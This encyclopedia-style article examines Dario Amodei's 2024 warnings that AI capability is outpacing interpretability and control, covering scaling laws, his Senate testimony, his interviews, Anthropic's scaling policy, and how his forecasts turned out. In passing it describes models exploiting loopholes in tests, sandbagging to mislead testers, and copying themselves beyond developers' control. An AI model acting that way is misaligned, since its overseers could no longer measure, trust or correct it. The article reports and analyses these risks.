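# Dario Amodei's 2024 warning that AI capabilities could outpace understanding and control

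## Amodei, Anthropic and the terms of the debate

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In interviews during 2024 he warned that AI models were improving faster than anyone's ability to understand how they work, and that developers and governments could lose control of them as a result. Anthropic made a related argument in a policy post the same year. No single speech or essay from 2024 contains the whole warning. Amodei stated it most fully in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it.

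### Amodei's career

Amodei studied physics and earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he recalled that he had hoped to find treatments for major diseases and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually do the most to speed up that work. By 2016 he was also working on the technology's risks.

Amodei's first AI job was at the Chinese internet company Baidu, where he built speech recognition systems with the researcher Andrew Ng. In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described varying the size of the network and the amount of data independently. The systems improved as he increased each, and improved further with longer training, though he did not measure the effect precisely at the time. He then worked at Google Brain, at that time Google's AI laboratory, and at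 OpenAI, where he became vice president of research. His work at OpenAI covered both the AI capabilities he later warned about and efforts to understand and control them. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*, he led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and also ran several teams on long-term safety, whose work included how to make AI systems more interpretable.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues who had come to believe early on that more computation and more data would improve AI at "all kinds of cognitive tasks". In 2021 seven of them, including his sister Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose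 as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) reported that Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation well above $1.5 trillion, which made each of its founders a multibillionaire. Amodei is warning about a product he sells. His interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations had already put to him the cynical view that the talk of a mission was marketing. His financial stake is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company, though it does not make the warning false.

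### How training produces a mechanism nobody wrote

Amodei's example of ordinary software is a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. A language model is instead a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers in the calculation that start out more or less random.

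Training gives the model's parameters useful values. The model receives a stretch of text and computes probabilities for the next token. The training program then compares these with the actual next token and calculates the loss, a number that is small if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. The program uses calculus to find which way a tiny change to each parameter would reduce the loss, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and moves on to more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) ran this cycle 250,000 times for most of their models, with about half a million tokens in each round.

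No one decides what a particular parameter is for. Engineers gave the largest version of GPT-2 a depth of 48 layers and a width of 1,600 numbers per layer, which works out to about 1.5 billion parameters by a rule of thumb (twelve times the layers times the square of the width). Training then set the values of those parameters. Even the engineers' choices matter less than one might expect. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3 percent of the same loss.

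Developers usually train a model further after this, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, a method Amodei helped to invent. This changes what counts as a good output, but the parameters are still adjusted automatically, and nobody writes the mechanism that produces the output.

Amodei borrows a comparison from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, who likes to say that developers grow these systems more than they build them. A developer chooses the architecture, data and training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but neither designs the exact result. Unlike a gardener, a developer can read every parameter in its own model and record every step of every calculation, but it can't explain what the billions of numbers are doing together.

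### What a scaling law measures

At OpenAI, Amodei's informal impression from Baidu became a measurement. Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, led the work with Sam McCandlish, and Amodei guided it. The team trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, then recorded the loss of each on text held back from training. As long as a model had plenty of data and trained until it had nearly stopped improving, its loss followed a simple curve:

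L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the tokens), and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion that the team fitted to its data. Because N_c is fixed, multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of about 16 percent. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and halving the loss would take a model some 9,000 times larger.

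The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over the text. On the fitted curve, it falls from about 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters to about 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rises from about 6 percent to about 10 percent, with a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens.

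The team found similar curves for the amount of data and computing power. Both have to grow along with model size, and the team estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei compared this to a chemical reaction that stops when one of its three ingredients runs out.

Scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments, and "law" is a strong word for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models because the slope differs from one experimental setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their own results and that the curves had to flatten out eventually. Amodei likewise said in that interview that "nothing but inductive inference" supported the expectation that the next two years would resemble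 the last ten.

A more important limit for the warning is that the loss measures prediction error on ordinary text, not how useful or dangerous a model is. Because it is an average over every token, it can fall by the same amount whether the model predicts slightly better everywhere or has picked up some rare and consequential skill. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on tasks that people care about. They drew a parallel with economic growth, whose smooth total does not show the particular inventions behind it.

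*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the small exponents in the scaling law as diminishing returns, which is correct for the loss. But capability, meaning what a model can do, does not necessarily improve slowly as well. Researchers usually measure capability by scores on a set of tasks, and those scores can rise sharply while the loss falls slowly. Amodei's claim about rapid progress therefore depends on the scores, and the scaling law adds only a reason to expect that bigger models will keep getting better at something.

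### Two meanings of "understanding"

Understanding a model can mean being able to predict what it will do or to explain how it does it, and people often have one ability without the other.

The scaling law allows prediction without explanation. Kaplan and colleagues likened their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its individual molecules. They hoped that someone would later find the underlying theory. Snowflakes are the opposite case, because a physicist can explain how one forms but can't predict its shape. Amodei lists them, along with economies and the development of the human brain, among systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

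Explaining why scaling works is also different from explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Amodei offered Fridman a guess about why scaling works, which he called "pure speculation". He suggested that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a somewhat larger one learns which verbs make sense, and a still larger one learns what makes a paragraph coherent. If the tail is smooth, improvement will be too. If he is right, this would explain the shape of the scaling curve, but a developer would still not know why a model left a particular figure out of its summary of a financial document.

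Interpretability researchers seek that second, more detailed kind of explanation. They look for the concepts a model represents internally and the steps by which it gets from a question to an answer. Amodei hopes the field will eventually produce something like an MRI scan, a check-up that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even if the model's behaviour looked fine. The alternative is behavioural testing, or judging a model only by what it says and does.

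In April 2025 Amodei wrote that because developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. This assumes that predicting a model's behaviour depends on explaining how it works. That may well be true for rare or concealed behaviour, but developers predict a good deal about their models from test results alone. Someone who thinks such tests are good enough can accept everything Amodei says about opacity without sharing his alarm.

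### Two meanings of "control"

In the technical sense, control is the ability of developers and overseers to keep a model's actions within intended limits and to stop or correct it. The term also has a political sense, which is the ability of a society's institutions and laws to govern the companies, officials and other people who build and use AI.

The technical worry is mostly about misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or actions that its developers did not intend. This need not involve anything like malice. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit a loophole in them, because the training process cannot distinguish this from passing legitimately. Misuse is a different problem, in which the model does what its user asks, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

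Success at technical control does not ensure political control and could make it harder, because a perfectly obedient model adds to the power of whoever gives it orders. In the November 2024 interview, Amodei said that he worried about the concentration of power, and that its abuse was "actually what I worry about more". In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he doubted whether "our social, political, and technological systems" were mature enough for the power that AI would bring.

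Amodei's remarks move between the technical and political meanings of control, sometimes within a sentence. His April 2025 essay is largely about technical control, but one of its remedies is export controls on chips, which he hoped would give interpretability research more time. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are engineering matters, but "required" brings in law. It makes sense to discuss both, since a developer that can stop a model must still choose to do so or be made to. But the evidence needs sorting, because a model that evades its restrictions in a test shows a weakness in technical control, while a safety bill that fails in a legislature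 shows one in political control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, falls somewhere between the two, as a set of rules the company wrote for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. The promise is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) says.

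The policy's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are numbered steps that match safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the original version to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. In October 2024 the company was working at ASL-2 and preparing for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) lists ASL-3 measures such as automatic filters on user prompts and model responses, and tighter limits on which employees can access a model's parameters. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the July 2026 version covers the levels in an appendix.

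## What Amodei said in 2024

Amodei was publicly warning about control of AI before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Much of what he said in 2024 developed an argument he had made to the US Senate in the summer of 2023.

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

On July 25, 2023, Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. Bias and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, he thought, AI could enable far more people to carry out biological attacks. He expected the risks of autonomy to come last. Most AI systems at the time only conversed with their users, but he wrote that as they gained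 the ability to act in the world by themselves, "we may face increasing challenges in controlling them". He warned that a sufficiently powerful system without safeguards could threaten all of humanity.

He had much better evidence for the biological risk than for the loss of control. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could fill in the steps of weapons production that textbooks leave out, and found that they could fill in some, "incompletely and unreliably". He reported no comparable study of control and relied instead on the pace of progress, which he called the single most important thing to understand about AI.

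He told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. This figure measures growth in what goes into a model, not in what the model can do or how hard it would be to control.

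Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on biology. He considered the long-term risks "at least potentially real" but too abstract to address directly through policy, and suggested that work on nearer dangers would serve as practice. He sounded more worried about timing when the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked whether countermeasures against superhuman AI were within reach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Amodei replied that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two or three years away "but might not be a whole lot more than that". He worried about whether researchers and governments could measure those risks and prepare for them in time.

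Amodei's warning in 2023 was recognisably the same as in 2024, but he was mostly concerned about testing. He said that developers could not easily discover everything bad a model might do without first releasing it widely. If nobody could measure the risk, he said, a regulator's approval would be "a rubber stamp". He mentioned interpretability only in passing, as work "designed to someday help with long-term risks". Russell connected understanding and control much more closely. He told the subcommittee that the internal principles of these systems "remain a mystery", and he wanted the law to force companies to recall any system that broke certain rules. He argued that a company facing that penalty would have a strong reason to find out how its systems worked, or to redesign them until it could.

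Amodei recommended that every new model have to pass a battery of tests before release, and suggested that these could include tests of its ability to escape control. He wrote that such standards might slow AI development substantially, because control was difficult even for developers who made safety a priority, and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He also defended building the technology at all, arguing that its benefits could be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand it to adversaries, and that the best defences against powerful AI often involved powerful AI.

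Amodei had set out the same three periods of risk two weeks earlier at a Fortune conference. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported that Amodei told the audience not to "freak out" about the existential risks, which were "not going to happen tomorrow". Asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but put the risk of them going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". He did not define going wrong, so the figure should not be read as an estimate of the chance of human extinction or of developers losing control.

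### The Ezra Klein interview

Amodei made his clearest remarks of 2024 about understanding lagging behind AI capabilities in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, the April 12 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. The next day, the writer Bill Benzon reprinted long extracts on his blog, New Savanna, in *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve*.

Klein had been following interpretability as a layman, and the previous year's much-hyped breakthroughs had not reassured him. He thought researchers had only the vaguest idea of some relationships inside toy models, which were a tiny fraction as complex as even the first version of Claude. He said only that one could perhaps imagine a path to interpreting a model with the "cognitive complexity of an inchworm", while companies were trying to create a superintelligence. Klein asked how Amodei felt about that, and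 how Klein himself should feel.

Amodei first said that researchers were making "substantial progress" in characterising "maybe the generation of models from six months ago", and that he thought the problem was "not hopeless". He then conceded the main point: "I share your concern that the field is progressing very quickly relative to that." By "the field" he meant AI development as a whole. He said Anthropic was putting as many resources into interpretability as it could, "but also, we have to keep up with the market".

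A steady six-month lag would not by itself mean that interpretability was being outpaced, since developers could in principle hold each new model back until researchers caught up. Amodei's concession about relative speed is more worrying because it implies that the gap could widen. His estimate also depends on what "characterise" means. Researchers who have identified some of the concepts a model represents have partly characterised it, but they may still be unable to explain most of its answers or rule out a dangerous one.

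His remark about the market explains why a developer might not wait even if the lag were short. He called the situation a dilemma. If Anthropic stopped, other American companies would carry on, and if a law stopped all of those, developers in other countries would remain. Better interpretability would not remove this incentive to continue unless the research moved so fast that waiting for it did not put a company at a disadvantage.

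Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei held it back, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a TIME profile for which Amodei gave an interview in May 2024. He knew that releasing the chatbot could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, but he feared the consequences. By the summer of 2023, Anthropic was competing directly with OpenAI, and on June 20, 2024, it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its introduction to another interview with Amodei that month, TIME noted that he had worried this competition might be a perilous race that could end badly.

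Amodei also told Klein that researchers had sometimes found "specific neurons" inside a model whose activity indicated whether the model was making a true or false statement. His explanation was that a model trained on internet text has to predict both true and false writing, so it is useful for the model to keep track of which is which. He hoped developers could use the signal to detect lies or to train models not to lie. But he would not call the models intentionally deceptive and declined to "ascribe agency or motivation to them", at least at that stage.

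He was more willing to talk about autonomy as a future problem. In the interview, he described a later AI Safety Level, ASL-4, at which models would be nearly able to copy themselves and survive outside their developers' control. He thought that level might arrive between 2025 and 2028.

Much of the conversation concerned control in the political sense. Klein suggested that the rising cost of training would exclude everyone except the largest companies and governments, and Amodei basically agreed. As the head of a private company, he felt uncomfortable with the power these models might confer. When people asked what he would do with artificial general intelligence once he built it, he sometimes wondered whether they thought they were talking to a king. There was "something undemocratic about that much power concentration", he said. Klein had heard similar things from the heads of most AI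 companies, and it reminded him of the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet". He doubted that companies would honour their safety policies later, when far more money depended on breaking them.

Benzon shared the unease about power but not Amodei's confidence in bigger models. He wrote on New Savanna that he expected scaling to "top out" within a decade or two. He thought a small group of people who all believed in scaling were making enormous decisions about where the money went. If Benzon was right about scaling, interpretability researchers would have more time. Amodei could not rule out that scaling would stall, because he was only extrapolating from past progress, as he told Klein and later Fridman.

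### "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do. It focused on what he called "powerful AI", systems that are better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He summarised this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such systems might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and he hoped for large gains in mental health and in the economies of poor countries. He was less confident about politics, because he saw no strong reason to believe that AI would inherently advance democracy or peace.

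In this essay, Amodei described a world in which everything had gone right, so he assumed that developers had kept their systems under control and gave no evidence that they would. Its optimism therefore does not show that he had stopped worrying. He wrote that he and Anthropic usually talked more about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the likelihood of the dangers. He also disliked it when heads of AI companies sounded like propagandists for their own products.

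He focused on benefits this time because he thought people needed something to fight for as well as something to avoid. Fear is one kind of motivator, he wrote, but "it's not enough: we need hope as well". EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, a commentary from a legal technology organisation, quoted this passage with approval and concluded that progress never comes from a cynical focus on everything that can go wrong. Amodei, by contrast, saw reason to keep working on the risks because he thought they were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

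### The Lex Fridman interview

Amodei came closest to giving the full warning in 2024 in an interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast released on November 11. A little over an hour in, he explained the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). He said security and filters would mostly be enough at ASL-3 because models at that level were not yet autonomous. ASL-4 was harder, he said, because models might be clever enough to mislead the people testing them, for instance by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers would need a way to check a model without relying on the model's own statements, and he suggested interpretability as one option.

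The worry is that a test may not show what a model can do. If a model fails every time a tester asks it to plan a cyberattack, even over many attempts, the tester can conclude that it lacks the ability only if it was trying. More tests of the same kind would not settle the matter, because a model that held back once could hold back again. Evidence from inside the model might settle it, if researchers could distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is concealing it.

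This made interpretability more important than it had been in most of Amodei's earlier remarks. In April he had discussed internal signs of lying largely as a way to reduce false answers, and he had refused to attribute motives to the models. In November he was considering models that might work against their own testers, although he still placed them at a level no model had reached. Fridman also linked interpretability to deception when he introduced Chris Olah, another guest on the episode, giving the example of reading a model's internal activity to detect that it was trying to deceive the person it was talking to.

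Amodei gave Fridman a more hopeful account of competition than he had given Klein. He said Anthropic had set up an interpretability team early on, though the work had no commercial use for three or four years, and had published the results. Other companies then started teams, some because the work inspired them and others, he thought, because they didn't want to look less responsible. He called this a "race to the top". Both accounts can be true, since a company can copy its rival's safety research and still hurry to release its next model. The spread of interpretability teams therefore doesn't show whether understanding will catch up, which depends on whether the pressure to do safety research is stronger than the pressure to release models quickly.

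### How far he committed himself

Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, reported Amodei's remarks at a conference in San Francisco on November 20, nine days after the Fridman interview. Amodei said that current models were "not autonomous enough", and not smart enough, to pose much serious risk to people. He was concerned about agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which were then at an early stage. He said that people laughed when a chatbot said something a little unpredictable, but that developers would have to do "a better job of controlling the agents than that".

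Amodei was arguing that day with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had written that restricting AI meant "restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei replied that a brain is also just mathematics, since its neurons fire and add up signals. He was right that describing AI as math doesn't settle whether it should be restricted, since a model can be a calculation and still do harm.

In its September 2024 list of influential people in AI, TIME also judged that the technology did not yet pose existential threats, though this was the magazine's wording and not a quote from Amodei.

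Amodei's firmest claims in 2024 were about the present. He said that AI was advancing quickly, that interpretability was moving more slowly, and that competition made it hard for any one company to wait. He was much more careful about the future. The Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety* (2024), a profile from the charity that had funded his doctoral studies, quoted him in November as saying that AI was on "the steep part" of an exponential curve. It also reported that he was not certain about the risks and hoped he was wrong. He described deceptive or self-copying models as possibilities that developers should prepare for, but he did not predict in any of these remarks that developers would lose control.

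Amodei may have feared the abuse of power more than loss of control. His remark that he worried more about the abuse of power appears twice in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode. In the opening clip, he was comparing it with the question of whether people would still find meaning in their lives, about which he was optimistic. In the full passage, near the end of his part of the conversation, he said that the abuse of power was perhaps also a greater worry than the risk of AI acting autonomously. When Fridman remarked that concentrated and abused power could do immeasurable damage, Amodei answered that it was "very frightening".

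### Phrases from other years

Several of the phrases that best express Amodei's warning date from before or after 2024. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, was his first essay mainly about the lack of understanding of AI. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) quoted its best-known passage on April 24, so the essay was out by then. Amodei returned to the wider dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and he gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early that year.

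| Phrase | Date | Where Amodei used it |
|---|---|---|
| "maybe 10% or 20%" | July 10, 2023 | Fortune conference |
| "increasing challenges in controlling them" | July 25, 2023 | Written testimony to the Senate |
| "we have to keep up with the market" | April 12, 2024 | Interview with Ezra Klein |
| "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" | April 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* |
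| "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it" | April 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* |
| "handed almost unimaginable power" | January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| "near the end of the exponential" | Early 2026 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel |

Some of Amodei's later phrases express views he already held. In the line about the bus, for example, he repeated his point to Klein that it would be futile for one company or country to stop alone, and added that people can still choose the order in which they build things and how they use them.

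The line about an unprecedented lack of understanding is a bigger change from 2024. When Klein raised the weakness of interpretability that April, Amodei answered in a few sentences, starting with his colleagues' progress. A year later he raised it himself, writing that outsiders were often alarmed to learn that developers did not understand how their own creations worked, and that those outsiders were "right to be concerned".

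## The claim that capabilities will keep growing fast

Amodei's warning depends on AI continuing to improve quickly. He thought it probably would, because models had been getting better with scale for about a decade and he saw no convincing obstacle to further improvement.

### An argument from past performance

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei supported this claim by listing past objections that had failed. Critics had said that language models could learn grammar but not meaning, then that they could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. By 2024 they were saying that developers would run out of data, or that models could not reason. Each time, he said, either developers found a way around the problem or larger models turned out not to have it. He and his colleagues had also found similar scaling curves for images, video and mathematics, and later for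 other stages of training.

Amodei acknowledged that he had little theory to support this claim. In his April 2024 interview with Klein, which the Neoskeptics blog reproduces as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he said that his "only evidence" was that his predictions "appear to have been correct for the last few years". He expected them to stay correct "by induction". He said there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

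The induction covers both how models respond to more computing power and data, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured, and whether companies will keep paying for the increase. Amodei told Klein that his team was spending about $10,000 on a model at the time of GPT-1, while a leading model in early 2024 cost on the order of $100 million. Another increase of the same proportion would bring the price to $1 trillion. He expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, and he told Fridman that companies would want to build $100 billion clusters of chips by 2027. If that was not enough, they would need more scale or a more efficient way to use it. Spending can't keep growing like this for long, but Amodei's forecasts depended on only a few more years of growth.

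He also named several ways he could be wrong. Good training text might run out, though he thought this probably wouldn't become a real limit because models can generate some of their own training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had become better than any human at Go by playing only against itself. Models might also stop improving for some reason nobody understood, or need a new architecture. He had a strong instinct that there was no ceiling below human level. Above that level, he thought there was a lot of room for improvement in biology, where each specialist understands only a small part of the immune system, but perhaps very little in settling conflicts between people. He still allowed for "worlds where it doesn't happen in 100 years", though he thought there were fewer of them all the time.

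### The test scores of 2024

Scaling laws describe prediction error, so evidence that models were quickly becoming more useful had to come from tests. Anthropic collected some of this evidence in an October 2024 policy post, *The case for targeted regulation*.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can make a described change to the existing code of a real software project. Claude 2 solved 1.96 percent of the problems in October 2023. Devin, an AI system for software engineering, solved 13.5 percent in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 percent in October 2024. The last score comes from a later version of the test, SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as 500 problems that human annotators checked for errors. Some of the rise may come from this improvement to the test.

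On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 38.8 percent in November 2023 to 59.4 percent in June 2024 and 77.3 percent in September. Human experts score 81.2 percent, so models closed most of a 42-point gap in ten months. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to work through a problem at length before answering, achieved the September score. Amodei treated such models as a continuation of the same trend, but the scores came from different methods as well as different amounts of computing power.

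Scores like these exaggerate how sudden progress is. Researchers tend to choose tests that current models fail, and once models begin to pass, their scores climb steeply, then flatten near 100 percent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) admits he misread the early part of this curve. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a model that still fails nearly the whole test may be improving quickly.

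Anthropic made more cautious claims about danger than about scores. It wrote that frontier models still gave a would-be weapon maker relatively little help beyond existing software and the internet, but that this added help was growing rapidly.

### Thirty steps without a mistake

Near the top of a scale, an important improvement can look tiny, as Amodei explained to Klein when they discussed agents. A model might have to take 20 or 30 actions in a row to do the work of a junior software engineer or plan a child's birthday party. Unless its accuracy at each step is something like 99.9 percent, he said, it will very likely make a mistake somewhere.

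He did not work out the numbers, but the calculation is short. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ. For 30 steps:

- at 90 percent accuracy per step, the model succeeds about 4 percent of the time
- at 99 percent, about 74 percent of the time
- at 99.9 percent, about 97 percent of the time

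By the same formula, a model that is 99 percent accurate at each step can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it finish tasks ten times longer, about 693 steps, at the same success rate.

Real work doesn't fit the assumptions very well. An agent that runs its own code and sees an error message can often fix the mistake. But if it misunderstood the instructions at the start, it may do all 30 steps competently and still fail.

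Amodei guessed that agents would work well after one to four more generations of models, or within 3 to 24 months. That put the end of his range in April 2026. The research organisation METR tracks something close to what he described by estimating how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

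### How his forecasts turned out

| Forecast | When he made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work well in 3 to 24 months | April 2024 | Largely right for programming, less so for general computer use |
| ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025 | April 2024 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as a precaution |
| ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028 | April 2024 | Still open, though Anthropic has rewritten the policy that defined the levels |
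| About 90 percent on SWE-bench within a year | November 2024 | 80.9 percent at the end of 2025 |
| Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | November 2024 | Not reached by early 2026, when he moved his guess later |
| AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | March 2025 | True at Anthropic, by his account, but not in general |

Amodei's SWE-bench forecast is the easiest to check, and it was too high. He had hedged at the time ("I mean, I don't know"), and many others also guessed too high. The median forecast among 421 people in an AI Digest survey was 88 percent. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, because flawed questions probably make up only 5 to 10 percent of the test and 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, though no single model had solved that many. Models still gained 32 points, most of the roughly 40 that Amodei expected.

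Amodei got the date of ASL-3 right, but Anthropic defined the threshold, tested the model and made the decision. The company's report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), presents Claude Opus 4 as the first model it released under the new standard. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections. Its policy required them for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had lost confidence that the model was safe enough without the protections, but had not found that it was dangerous.

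Evidence from a competitor gives the claim some support. Epoch AI recorded that OpenAI raised its own rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey had given this only a 30 percent chance.

It may never be possible to score the ASL-4 forecast properly. Amodei told Klein that the level would cover models close to copying themselves and models that could give a country like North Korea a substantial military advantage. He told Fridman that it would also involve "some amount of acceleration" of AI research, but didn't say how much. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy (on February 24, 2026, according to GovAI).

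Models may already have met parts of the definition, if it is read loosely. In early 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had upended cybersecurity, proved that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. He thought that serious risks from autonomy had not yet arrived but "may not be far behind".

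His most important forecast was about powerful AI. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel, "We don't have that now," and said everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses in a datacenter existed. He put the chance of reaching that point within ten years at 90 percent. He also had a hunch that it would take one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". That moved his range from 2026 or 2027 to somewhere between early 2027 and early 2029. He also said he would not be surprised if his original date was off by a year or two, which meant nobody could call the forecast wrong before 2029.

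Judgments of Amodei's 2025 forecast about code can depend heavily on its wording. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, an essay generally sympathetic to fast timelines, judged it a bad prediction because the models of early 2025 were not ready and companies could not have adopted them so quickly. Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many people using its models. He also called it a weak criterion, since a model can write 90 percent of the lines of code while engineers still do much of the job.

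### How other forecasters did

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI predictions with what had happened and found that the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well, which fits Amodei's record too. Most other forecasters, including AI experts, were too cautious. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worse than the experts.

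Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026.

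Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he says his own forecasts were too slow as well, and he had put the chance of such a maths problem being solved by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent.

The results of the AI Digest survey were less dramatic. Its participants were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (they predicted 40 percent and the result was 40.7) and on a test of machine learning research. They were too high on SWE-bench and too low on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and models scored 82. People who extended the trend were about right for 2025, but progress in mathematics in 2026 was faster than many of them expected.

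### The objection that scaling would stall

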